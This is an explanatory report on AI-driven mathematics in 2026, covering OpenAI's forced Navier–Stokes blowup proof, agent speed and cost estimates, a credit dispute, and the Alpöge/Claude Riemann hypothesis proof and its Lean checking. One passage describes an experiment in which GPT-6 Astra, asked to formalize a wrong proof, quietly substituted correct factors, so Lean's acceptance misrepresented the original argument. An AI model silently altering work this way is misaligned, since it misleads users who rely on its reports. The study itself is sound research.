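In the blog post *Slopocalypse*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained that the collection was so disorganized that he could hardly find anything in it. He also suggested that OpenAI had released the proofs to grab as much as possible of the credit that mathematicians earn by solving open problems, even though solved problems are only a stand-in for new understanding.

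OpenAI replied that the manuscripts are "raw research data" and not polished articles. It acknowledged that results without Lean proofs may contain faults. OpenAI says in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it drew on the advisory group's recommendations, and it promises better citations and explanations in future releases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that the company will correct errors quickly, keep the old versions public and pay for workshops on understanding major AI results.

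OpenAI has a point, because it faced the opposite complaint in September, when it announced more than 100 solved problems without saying which ones. Publishing imperfect proofs is better than asking people to believe proofs they can't see. But calling the papers raw data doesn't answer the objection that somebody has to turn them into usable mathematics. OpenAI could have released fewer papers at a time, or had its model organize and rewrite them first. With the workshops, OpenAI at least acknowledges that understanding the results takes work that someone should pay for.

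On 26 October the company announced three more results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI released two of the proofs and withheld the third, which is 1,147 pages long, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Critics then objected to the secrecy.

### Tao's argument about digestion

Tao had described the problem in an essay seven weeks before the October release. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics at a reasonable cost, and asks what mathematicians want from a solution.

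Tao starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and adds a requirement each time he finds that a worthless result would meet the goal. A wrong proof would meet the original goal, so someone has to verify the proof. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so someone has to explain it. The explanation has little effect until other mathematicians absorb it and use the ideas in their own work. Finally, the result should enter the textbooks, in its natural generality and with the best proof instead of the first one. This stage is the slowest and, in Tao's view, the most valuable.

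AI has sped up finding proofs and, with the help of Lean, verifying them. The stages after verification still depend on experts' attention, which has not increased. Proofs therefore pile up unread, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". He expects journals, prizes and hiring committees to cope badly with an abundance of proofs, because they developed when proofs were scarce.

Tao finds that AI-written text often dwells on trivial steps and hurries through the new ones, which can make a proof harder to understand. Even a very polished proof can be hard to learn from, because it lacks the awkward passages with which a human author shows the reader where the difficulties are. As a young man, Tao struggled through the mathematician Jean Bourgain's papers in great frustration, and that struggle taught him how Bourgain thought.

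Counting solved problems used to be a fair way to measure progress, because people who solved a hard problem usually developed a new method and taught it to others. A model can now produce a solution without doing either. Tao therefore proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even when a computer has verified it.

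M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, objected by asking why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but remain incapable of explaining the proofs. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay that shares Tao's concern, replies that it makes no such assumption and asks only that acceptance wait for the explanation. The assumption that Tao adopts for the sake of argument also implies that AI will get considerably better at writing up proofs. Better explanations would help people digest proofs faster, but people would still need time to absorb the explanations.

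Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind raises a different objection, that knowing a statement is true has value even if nobody understands why. This seems right, and it makes Tao's publication rule look too strict. A computer scientist who needs to know whether a fast algorithm exists can use a verified answer at once. The objection doesn't affect Tao's main point, though, because mathematicians can learn that more statements are true without understanding mathematics better.

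The distinction also matters for claims that AI is about to surpass mathematicians. In July 2026 Tsimerman, who had helped check the unit distance proof and had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions. The October release is strong evidence about AI's ability to produce proofs, but much weaker evidence about its ability to produce good definitions, whose value becomes clear only after other mathematicians have worked with them for some time.

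## The Navier–Stokes proof and the measurement of speed

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the proof, if it holds up, as the most important yet by an AI model by a significant margin. OpenAI also published how much the agents wrote. With these figures, outsiders can estimate how much of the speed came from fast agents and how much from the number of agents.

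### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to every point in the fluid. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

∇·u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity and *p* its pressure. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The right side adds up the forces on the parcel: pressure differences, viscosity (internal friction, of strength ν) and any outside force *f*, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid is incompressible.

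Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call a blowup or singularity. The fluid's motion can gather energy into ever smaller and faster swirls, while friction spreads the energy out. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* says that the French mathematician Jean Leray proved in 1934 that smooth motion lasts for at least a short time, and that a rougher kind of solution lasts forever. Nobody could prove whether smooth motion also lasts forever. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

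The official problem has four versions, and settling any one of them solves it. Versions A and B claim that without an outside force the motion always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in space that repeats periodically. Versions C and D claim that with some smooth outside force it can break down. OpenAI proved C, and D follows from the same construction. The manuscript *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that, for any viscosity, a smooth force can set a resting fluid in motion and make its speed grow without limit as a certain moment approaches, although its total energy stays bounded. A smooth force and all its rates of change vary without jumps or infinities, so the force can't produce infinite speed just by becoming infinite itself.

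If the equation includes an outside force *f*, a mathematician can work backward by choosing almost any motion of an incompressible fluid, putting it into the equation and defining *f* as whatever is left over. The difficulty is choosing a motion that reaches infinite speed while *f* stays smooth.

OpenAI's solution is a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid in its core spirals inward and escapes upward and downward, and the core keeps getting thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the core's radius and height shrink roughly in proportion to τ^½, and its highest speeds grow roughly in proportion to τ^−½. The exact exponents differ slightly, and the proof depends on the difference. When τ has fallen to a millionth of its earlier value, the core is about a thousandth as wide and tall, so it has about a billionth of the volume, and it moves about a thousand times as fast.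 Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core has only about a thousandth of its earlier energy, which is how the speed can become infinite without infinite energy.

With the core alone, the force needed to keep up the motion would also become infinite in the ring where the core joins the calmer fluid outside, so the proof adds bursts of ripples there. A tiny outside force starts each burst, which then grows by drawing energy from neighboring layers of fluid that move at different speeds. The momentum the ripples carry cancels the infinite part of the force and leaves a smooth remainder.

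Many experts care more about the version without an outside force. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most of them leave the force, *f*, out when they write the problem down, because they assumed it made no difference. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta Magazine, when discussing earlier results for fluids in a container, that the fluid may form a singularity because of the wall, but without a wall "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". A specially designed force is also outside help. Scientific American expected some mathematicians to say that OpenAI had solved the problem only through a loophole.

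The official problem description contained the loophole from the start, however, so OpenAI did not weaken the question to suit its answer. Fefferman said he was thrilled that the problem was solved. The objection is a good reason to consider the result less deep than an unforced blowup would be, but it is weak support for saying that the prize problem is still open.

Scientific American also wrote that the equations had turned out to be "fundamentally flawed", which overstates the practical significance. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, although it consists of molecules, and no real fluid can reach infinite speed. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes Tao as saying, a few days before the announcement, that a blowup would not radically change how people model weather or climate.

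### How far the proofs have been checked

OpenAI published a Lean version along with the 166-page manuscript. The computer checked only the Lean version, so the manuscript could still contain mistakes. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the two and finds that they don't match step by step. In one place, the manuscript bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. In another, the Lean version proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

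A small experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked it to write the argument in Lean. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so a user who checked only whether Lean accepted it would have thought the original argument was sound. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's manuscript contains an error. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but want referees to examine the written proof as they would any other.

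Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have worked through the proof in detail. Their *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), which is about 180 pages long, rewrites the construction of the vortex in a more readable form. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematics of their own, although they added a simplified model that explains the core more clearly. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), which followed in November, covers the ripples.

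On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, announced a proof of the unforced version. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they relied heavily on AI and followed one of the routes experts had expected to work. They calculated an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao calls the general strategy clear but thinks their paper needs more work before it counts as a properly written proof.

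Reports differ on how complete the evidence is. Tao says the proof comes with a Lean formalization. A day later, Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported that the authors had not released the key numerical calculation behind their 79-page paper. Both could be right if the Lean code assumes the result of that calculation. Tao is much better qualified to judge the mathematics, but he was describing the proof on the day it appeared and did not say he had verified it. The unforced blowup is therefore a credible claim by leading specialists that mathematicians still have to confirm.

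### The run, step by step

Nearly everything known about the September run comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 28 August the company began training an internal model it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group.

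| Stage | Who did the work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations, without an outside force | Nearly 100 agents | About 50 hours |
| Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, with a force | About 10,000 agents | Finished about 88 hours after the first launch |
| Translation into Lean and verification | GPT-6 Astra | 17 more hours |

The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI had included them among several "easier" problems, and the solution surprised its researchers.

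The 88 hours must include the Euler run. Quanta Magazine's account reads as if they began after the Euler result, but that would put the proof 138 hours after the start, on 6 September at the earliest, and OpenAI dates it to 5 September.

During the work on Navier–Stokes, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, out of about 300 billion across all problems. OpenAI attempted all six Millennium Prize Problems that were open at the time and announced a solution to one. It has not described what the agents tried on the others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports Tao's complaint that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches, although dead ends often lead to later discoveries.

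Scientific American's first story said that OpenAI had finished the job with a single prompt. OpenAI's own account contradicts this. Its staff made a series of decisions during the run:

- They chose the problems, after hearing that other people had made progress.
- They gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others.
- When the Euler solution arrived, they judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the Euler solution.
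- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.
- They switched to a further trained version of the model partway through.

These decisions are more like a research director's than a coauthor's. If OpenAI's account is complete, the staff supplied no mathematical ideas. But they decided which results deserved more effort, and an agent given only the problem statement would not have had the Euler solution to start from.

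### Earlier work and the dispute over credit

The agents could also draw on years of work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. After 2013, most specialists looked for blowups with computer simulations and then tried to make the results rigorous. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needs no computer. He and Córdoba build a solution in infinitely many layers, each with finer and faster ripples than the one before. Tao (2026) explains in a social media post that the coarse layers amplify the fine ones exponentially, so each new layer takes over at the right moment before the blowup.

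By 2023 they had proved a blowup for the Euler equations this way, but adding up infinitely many layers made the outside force rough. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) reports that the force had a well-behaved first derivative, whereas a smooth force must have derivatives of every order. Alpöge and Buckmaster spent about a year trying to make the force smooth, with the help of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They made little progress until 15 August, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They planned to spend longer on a readable version, but published on the night of 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

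Scientific American reports that when Buckmaster released the papers, he alleged that OpenAI had turned to the forcing approach after hearing about his and Alpöge's progress. The two had used Codex throughout and had assumed that their prompts were private. Buckmaster said that OpenAI denied giving its model access to the prompts but would not say whether user data had gone into training. He also said that OpenAI offered to let him write the Navier–Stokes paper without Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* takes its title from the reply Buckmaster says he got when he threatened to go public.

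Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It concedes it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It acknowledges that the pair proved the forced Euler result first, and points out that its own Euler result is different.

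Both sides agree that the rumor came before OpenAI's run. They disagree about what else reached OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has the training records that could settle it. The mathematics is only limited evidence. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said the Euler proof used totally different means, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. In both methods, a large flow amplifies finer ripples. However, Tao says the fine layers in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method barely affect the coarse ones, whereas OpenAI's proof depends on ripples that push back on the main vortex. Some of the similarity could also have come from published papers, which the agents could read.

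The manuscript OpenAI released on 8 September cites nothing by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story, and this omission is hard to defend. Lei and Ren cite the two mathematicians' work in the introduction to the rewrite. Understanding AI makes the broader criticism that spending millions to overtake an academic who has promising early results gives mathematicians a reason to keep their work secret.

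The dispute also affects what the 88 hours measure. Even without details, a rumor that a famous problem has been solved is useful, because it gives a company reason to spend millions of dollars on computing to solve it.

### Forty-one tokens a second

OpenAI's figures are enough for a rough calculation of the agents' speed. Suppose all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, and compare them with a person speaking at 150 words a minute:

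| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per agent | 130 billion / 10,000 | 13 million |
| Running time in seconds | 88 × 3,600 | 316,800 |
| Average speed of one agent | 13 million / 316,800 | 41 tokens a second |
| Speed of speech | 150 words / 60 seconds / 0.75 words per token | 3.3 tokens a second |
| Agent compared with speech | 41 / 3.3 | About 12 times |
| Parallel work | 10,000 × 88 hours | 880,000 agent-hours |
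| In working years | 880,000 / 2,000 hours | 440 years |

Together the agents wrote as fast as 123,000 people talking at once. Each agent wrote 12 times as fast as a person talks, and the remaining factor of 10,000 came from the number of agents, so most of the advantage was collective in Bostrom's terms.

The 880,000 agent-hours are a maximum, because OpenAI moved many agents to the problem only after the Euler result. If the Euler run began at the first launch and the full group started when that run ended, the group would have had only 38 hours and done 380,000 agent-hours of work, or 190 working years. Each agent would have averaged 95 tokens a second, about 29 times the speed of speech. Agents also spend time waiting for code to run, so they write faster than their average when they aren't waiting. Even with these corrections, the number of agents contributes far more to the group's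 total speed than the speed of each agent does.

A token is a piece of text, so counting tokens doesn't show that each agent thought 12 times as fast as a mathematician. A mathematician can think silently for an hour and then write one sentence that solves the problem. The agents' 130 billion tokens include computer code, messages to other agents, repeated explanations and failed attempts. If the manuscript's 166 pages have about 500 words each, it contains roughly 110,000 tokens, or less than one for every million that the agents wrote.

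Even for the same model, more text doesn't mean more progress. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote less and scored higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

### Eighty-eight hours and ninety years

Hindustan Times compared the agents' 88 hours with the 90 years the question had been open, but the two numbers measure different things. The 90 years are the time between Leray's paper and the solution, during which a changing group of people worked on the problem now and then, alongside teaching and other research. The 88 hours are the running time of thousands of agents working on little else.

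Comparing hours of work would be fairer, but nobody has counted the hours people spent on the problem. If, to use invented figures, 50 specialists each gave it a fifth of their working time for 40 years, they would have spent 400 working years, about the same as the 440 agent-years calculated above. Other plausible assumptions would make the human total much smaller or much larger.

The 88-hour figure also excludes the preparation. Mathematicians had spent the 90 years developing tools, and the model learned from their papers before it started. OpenAI's manuscript builds on techniques from articles published between 1982 and 2022. Agents with only the mathematics of 1934 would have faced a much harder task. People could read the same articles and had not found the proof, so the agents did add something new, but comparing 88 hours with 90 years doesn't measure how quickly they did it.

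Alpöge and Buckmaster are a better comparison group for speed. They worked on a closely related problem at the same time, with weaker AI models and without thousands of agents, and took about a year. OpenAI took 50 hours for the unforced version of the Euler problem, which mathematicians generally consider harder. This is strong evidence that the newer system finds proofs much faster. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of a better model, more computing power and the knowledge that someone else was close.

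### What the run cost

OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Bubeck estimated the cost at several million. Live Science reports from the same day's press conference that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

The higher figure probably covers all the problems OpenAI attempted. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at that price. These estimates are only a rough guide to OpenAI's own expenses, because the internal model is not for sale and the estimates exclude the text the agents read and the cost of training the model.

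$6.5 million for 880,000 agent-hours is about $7.40 an hour, or $15,000 for a working year. That would be very cheap if an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a mathematician's, but no one knows how the two compare. The whole run cost several times the $1 million prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim.

### Does AI think 10 to 100 times faster?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known general claim about AI's speed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected a future system, which he called "powerful AI", to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In a footnote he added that existing systems were already about that fast, since they could write a page in perhaps 20 seconds. For a page of 400 words, that is about 27 tokens a second.

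Whether this falls within his range depends on what people are doing in the comparison. The rates for people in this table are round assumptions:

| Human activity | Words | Tokens a second | An agent at 41 tokens a second is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 150 a minute | 3.3 | 12 times |
| Fast typing | 120 a minute | 2.7 | 15 times |
| Writing by hand | 25 a minute | 0.56 | 74 times |
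| Writing a finished text | 1,000 in an eight-hour day | 0.046 | About 900 times |

Large commercial models have generally written about 50 to 200 tokens a second, 15 to 60 times the speed of speech. Special chips allow much higher speeds. In February 2026 OpenAI advertised a small coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, at over 1,000 tokens a second, or 300 times the speed of speech. Models also read much faster than they write, because they can process many tokens of a document at once. Amodei's range is about right for reading and writing text, and too low for some models.

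The last row of the table is the most misleading, though it is also the most tempting to quote. A writer who finishes 1,000 words in a day spends most of that day thinking, looking things up and deleting bad sentences. An agent generating 41 tokens a second produces a first draft of the same length in about half a minute. A fair comparison would measure how long each takes to produce text of the same quality.

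For this reason, Amodei's numbers do not support the more common claim that AI *thinks* 10 to 100 times faster than people. He didn't quite make that claim, and he noted that such a system might have to wait for the physical world or for the software it uses. Programmers already face this problem when their code waits for tests and review.

### Ten bits a second

Human speed can also be measured without counting words. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in bits how much information people's behavior expresses. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

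A skilled typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader could guess most letters from the ones before, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in very different activities. A champion at solving Rubik's Cube blindfolded first inspects the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, and picking out one of them takes 65 bits, so the champion absorbs about 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that human senses take in around a billion bits a second, and they consider why so little of this reaches behavior an unsolved puzzle.

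The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep a person standing or help them recover from a stumble. Counting these would make the rate vastly higher. He is right about the nervous system as a whole, but the objection matters less for deliberate tasks such as typing, which people usually compare with AI. A more serious limitation for that comparison is that the method measures what a person expresses or remembers. A chess player who considers a move for ten minutes and then plays it has expressed only a few bits, and the estimate does not show how much thinking led to them.

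The same method gives the agents a rate of about 150 bits a second, 15 times the typist's, because they produce 41 tokens a second and a token of English has nearly four characters. This matches the ratio in the table because both calculations measure text. It would be misleading to call AI millions of times faster by comparing 10 bits a second with the billions of operations that a chip performs, because that compares a person's behavior with a machine's internal workings. A person's brain also does far more than the person's behavior shows.

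### Which problems ten thousand agents can share

Since most of the advantage in September came from the number of agents, getting a similar advantage on other problems depends on how well those problems can be divided. Searching is easy to divide. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts produce at least one success about 10 percent of the time, and 10,000 almost always do. But copies of one model are not really independent. They share the same training and may have the same weaknesses, just as 10,000 copies of KataGo would all have lost to the ring of stones. OpenAI's instruction to explore different approaches was presumably meant to reduce this problem.

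As with the 100-hour job in the first section, extra workers don't shorten a sequence of dependent steps. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the greatest possible gain:

Speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Here *N* is the number of workers and *s* is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. If that share is 1 percent, 100 workers finish about 50 times as fast as one worker, and 10,000 workers finish about 99 times as fast, so the extra 9,900 workers only double the speed. The real gain would be smaller, because the formula ignores the time workers spend informing each other. A hundred workers can form 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 can form almost 50 million, which is one reason to organize them in groups.

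The September run had such a sequence. The agents on Navier–Stokes received the Euler solution only after others had found it, and the groups exchanged insights only after developing them. A model also writes one token at a time, so at 41 tokens a second the longest possible chain of reasoning in 88 hours was 13 million tokens, even if agents passed it from one to another. A person speaking during working hours would need a little over half a year to say that much. Together the agents produced 440 working years of reasoning, but the longest possible chain was only about half a year, which was enough for this problem. A problem that needs a ten-year chain of reasoning would take them more than two months at the same speed, whether OpenAI used 10,000 agents or a million.

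The length of other steps doesn't depend on the agents. An experiment on how cells grow over three weeks takes three weeks, and a medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years. In mathematics, the wait is for people to read the proof. The proof was finished after 88 hours and the Lean version after about 105. OpenAI published both a week after the start of the run, but the second half of the readable version appeared only in November.

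## The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, the same day he and Buckmaster announced their unforced Navier–Stokes result. Many mathematicians had considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. In August, Anthropic had reported a smaller result by Claude on the same subject, and experts had said its method would not lead to a proof. They were probably right about that method, but the proof released 102 days later used a different one.

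### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25 percent of the numbers up to 100 but 7.8 percent of those up to one million. A formula from calculus, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*. For one million it gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how large the error in this estimate can become.

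In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error with the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The same function is also a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/p^s), for each prime *p*, so it contains information about all the primes. The variable *s* is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and corresponds to a point on a plane. The sum has a finite value only where the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other point except *s* = 1.

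The zeros of the function are the points where ζ(s) = 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find, and mathematicians call them trivial. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on a vertical line called the critical line.

If θ is the largest real part of any zero, the error in the prime estimate grows roughly like x^θ. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so θ can't be less than 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, θ is 1/2 and the error is as small as possible. For x = 10²⁰, x^0.5 is 10¹⁰, while x^0.9 is a hundred million times as large.

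### Why 67.2 percent was not two thirds of a proof

On 10 August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude first tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the problem. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of programs and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

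The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, less than 1/4,000 of the number OpenAI's agents wrote for Navier–Stokes. Even if all the tokens came from the second session, each subagent would have averaged only about 4 tokens a second, barely faster than a person talks. The subagents presumably spent much of the time waiting for programs to finish, or didn't all run at once. Generation speed therefore explains little of this result.

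The Riemann hypothesis is about every nontrivial zero, and one exception would refute it, so the figure of 67.2 percent does not amount to two thirds of a proof. Even 100 percent would not prove it, as Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explains. The percentage is a limit over more and more zeros, and sufficiently rare exceptions don't affect it. Perfect squares are a simpler example. There are 1,000 squares among the first million whole numbers (0.1 percent) and a million among the first trillion (0.0001 percent). In the limit, 100 percent of whole numbers are not squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

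The August result also doesn't improve the estimate of how many primes there are below a given number, because the error in that estimate depends on the zero farthest to the right, not on how many zeros are on the critical line.

Claude's method yields a result about only a share of the zeros because it relies on averages, which can show that something is common but can't exclude a rare exception. Claude combined recent work on the zeros with a paper from 2000, then used an inequality that turns averages into a minimum count. In a much simplified version, if some numbers add up to 100 and their squares add up to 150, at least 67 of them must be different from zero, because the count can't be less than 100² / 150. According to the paper whose listed author is Claude, the constants 2/3 and 0.6725 had already appeared in work from the 1970s that assumed the Riemann hypothesis.

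James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof either. But Maynard thought Claude had probably supplied a "new real idea" that the problem needed, and he praised Anthropic for not overhyping it.

### The route Alpöge and Claude took in November

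Alpöge released computer code and a four-page note sketching the argument. Maier (2026) summarizes the sketch in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting.

To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial (an expression such as x³ − 2x + 1) that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 solutions. If the polynomial is zero 20 times over at each solution, as (x − 3)²⁰ is at x = 3, there can be at most 50. Mathematicians call this repetition multiplicity, and without it the bound is too weak.

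Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and whole numbers have none. The note describes a substitute, a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift replaces one extra degree of multiplicity. A weighted count of the primes up to *X* would need about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes up to one million.

This has little in common with August's inequality about averages, and Maynard's judgment of that inequality still looks right. But he was assessing one method, which is weak evidence about when someone will find another. Scientific American opened its August article by saying that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week before. That was a fair description of the mathematics then available, but a model had found something new in the field when a non-mathematician encouraged it, and that was more useful for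 predicting what happened in November.

OpenAI's October release contained a stronger hint, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This says that θ is smaller than 1 by some fixed amount. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see even this proved in his lifetime, and called the November result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

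### How Lean's users checked 17 million lines

Volunteers counted 175,187 files in the Lean code, containing about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (intermediate results), with no explanatory comments. Nobody could referee this much code by reading it, but nobody had to because, as Hindustan Times explains, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against basic axioms. The kernel follows fixed rules and is not a language model, so the check doesn't rely on another AI's judgment.

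A day after the release, the people who develop and use Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and Mathlib (Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems), applies four criteria that a mathematics blog had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

| Criterion | Fault it guards against | How the communities checked it |
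|---|---|---|
| The statement is correct | A definition that differs slightly from Riemann's | Experts had vetted the version in Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Missing or broken files | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
| The code proves that statement | A theorem that only looks like the hypothesis | Two tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof is valid | A false step, or a bug in one checker | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers examined the output |

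The first criterion deserves the most attention because only people can judge it. Here, David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described the statement in a peer-reviewed paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Claude's argument.

Another check avoids complex numbers. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of every whole number *n* above 5,040 is less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*). For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880.

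The third criterion prevents a file from redefining "zeta function" as something easier and then proving a theorem with the right name. The communities therefore wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement and confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

For the fourth criterion, programmers had written checkers in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is consistent. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

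Some checks took longer than the announcement suggested. According to Maier, Lean's default kernel had replayed the files one by one, but its run over the complete export had not finished by the morning of 22 November. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, was still waiting for one of the comparison runs.

Later checks have made that gap unimportant. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. He had also checked the original on the University of Waterloo's computers, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested both versions separately.

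Understanding AI wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. This overlooks the chance that the theorem was misstated, though that chance is remote here. The theorem is about as certain as a new theorem can be. It is more certain than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript in one respect, because Alpöge published no paper that could differ from the code.

The checks cover slightly less than some headlines claim. Besides the original hypothesis, Alpöge proved the version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33 and so on. His theorems don't cover the much larger family of functions that mathematicians often include in the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

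### The missing paper and the prize

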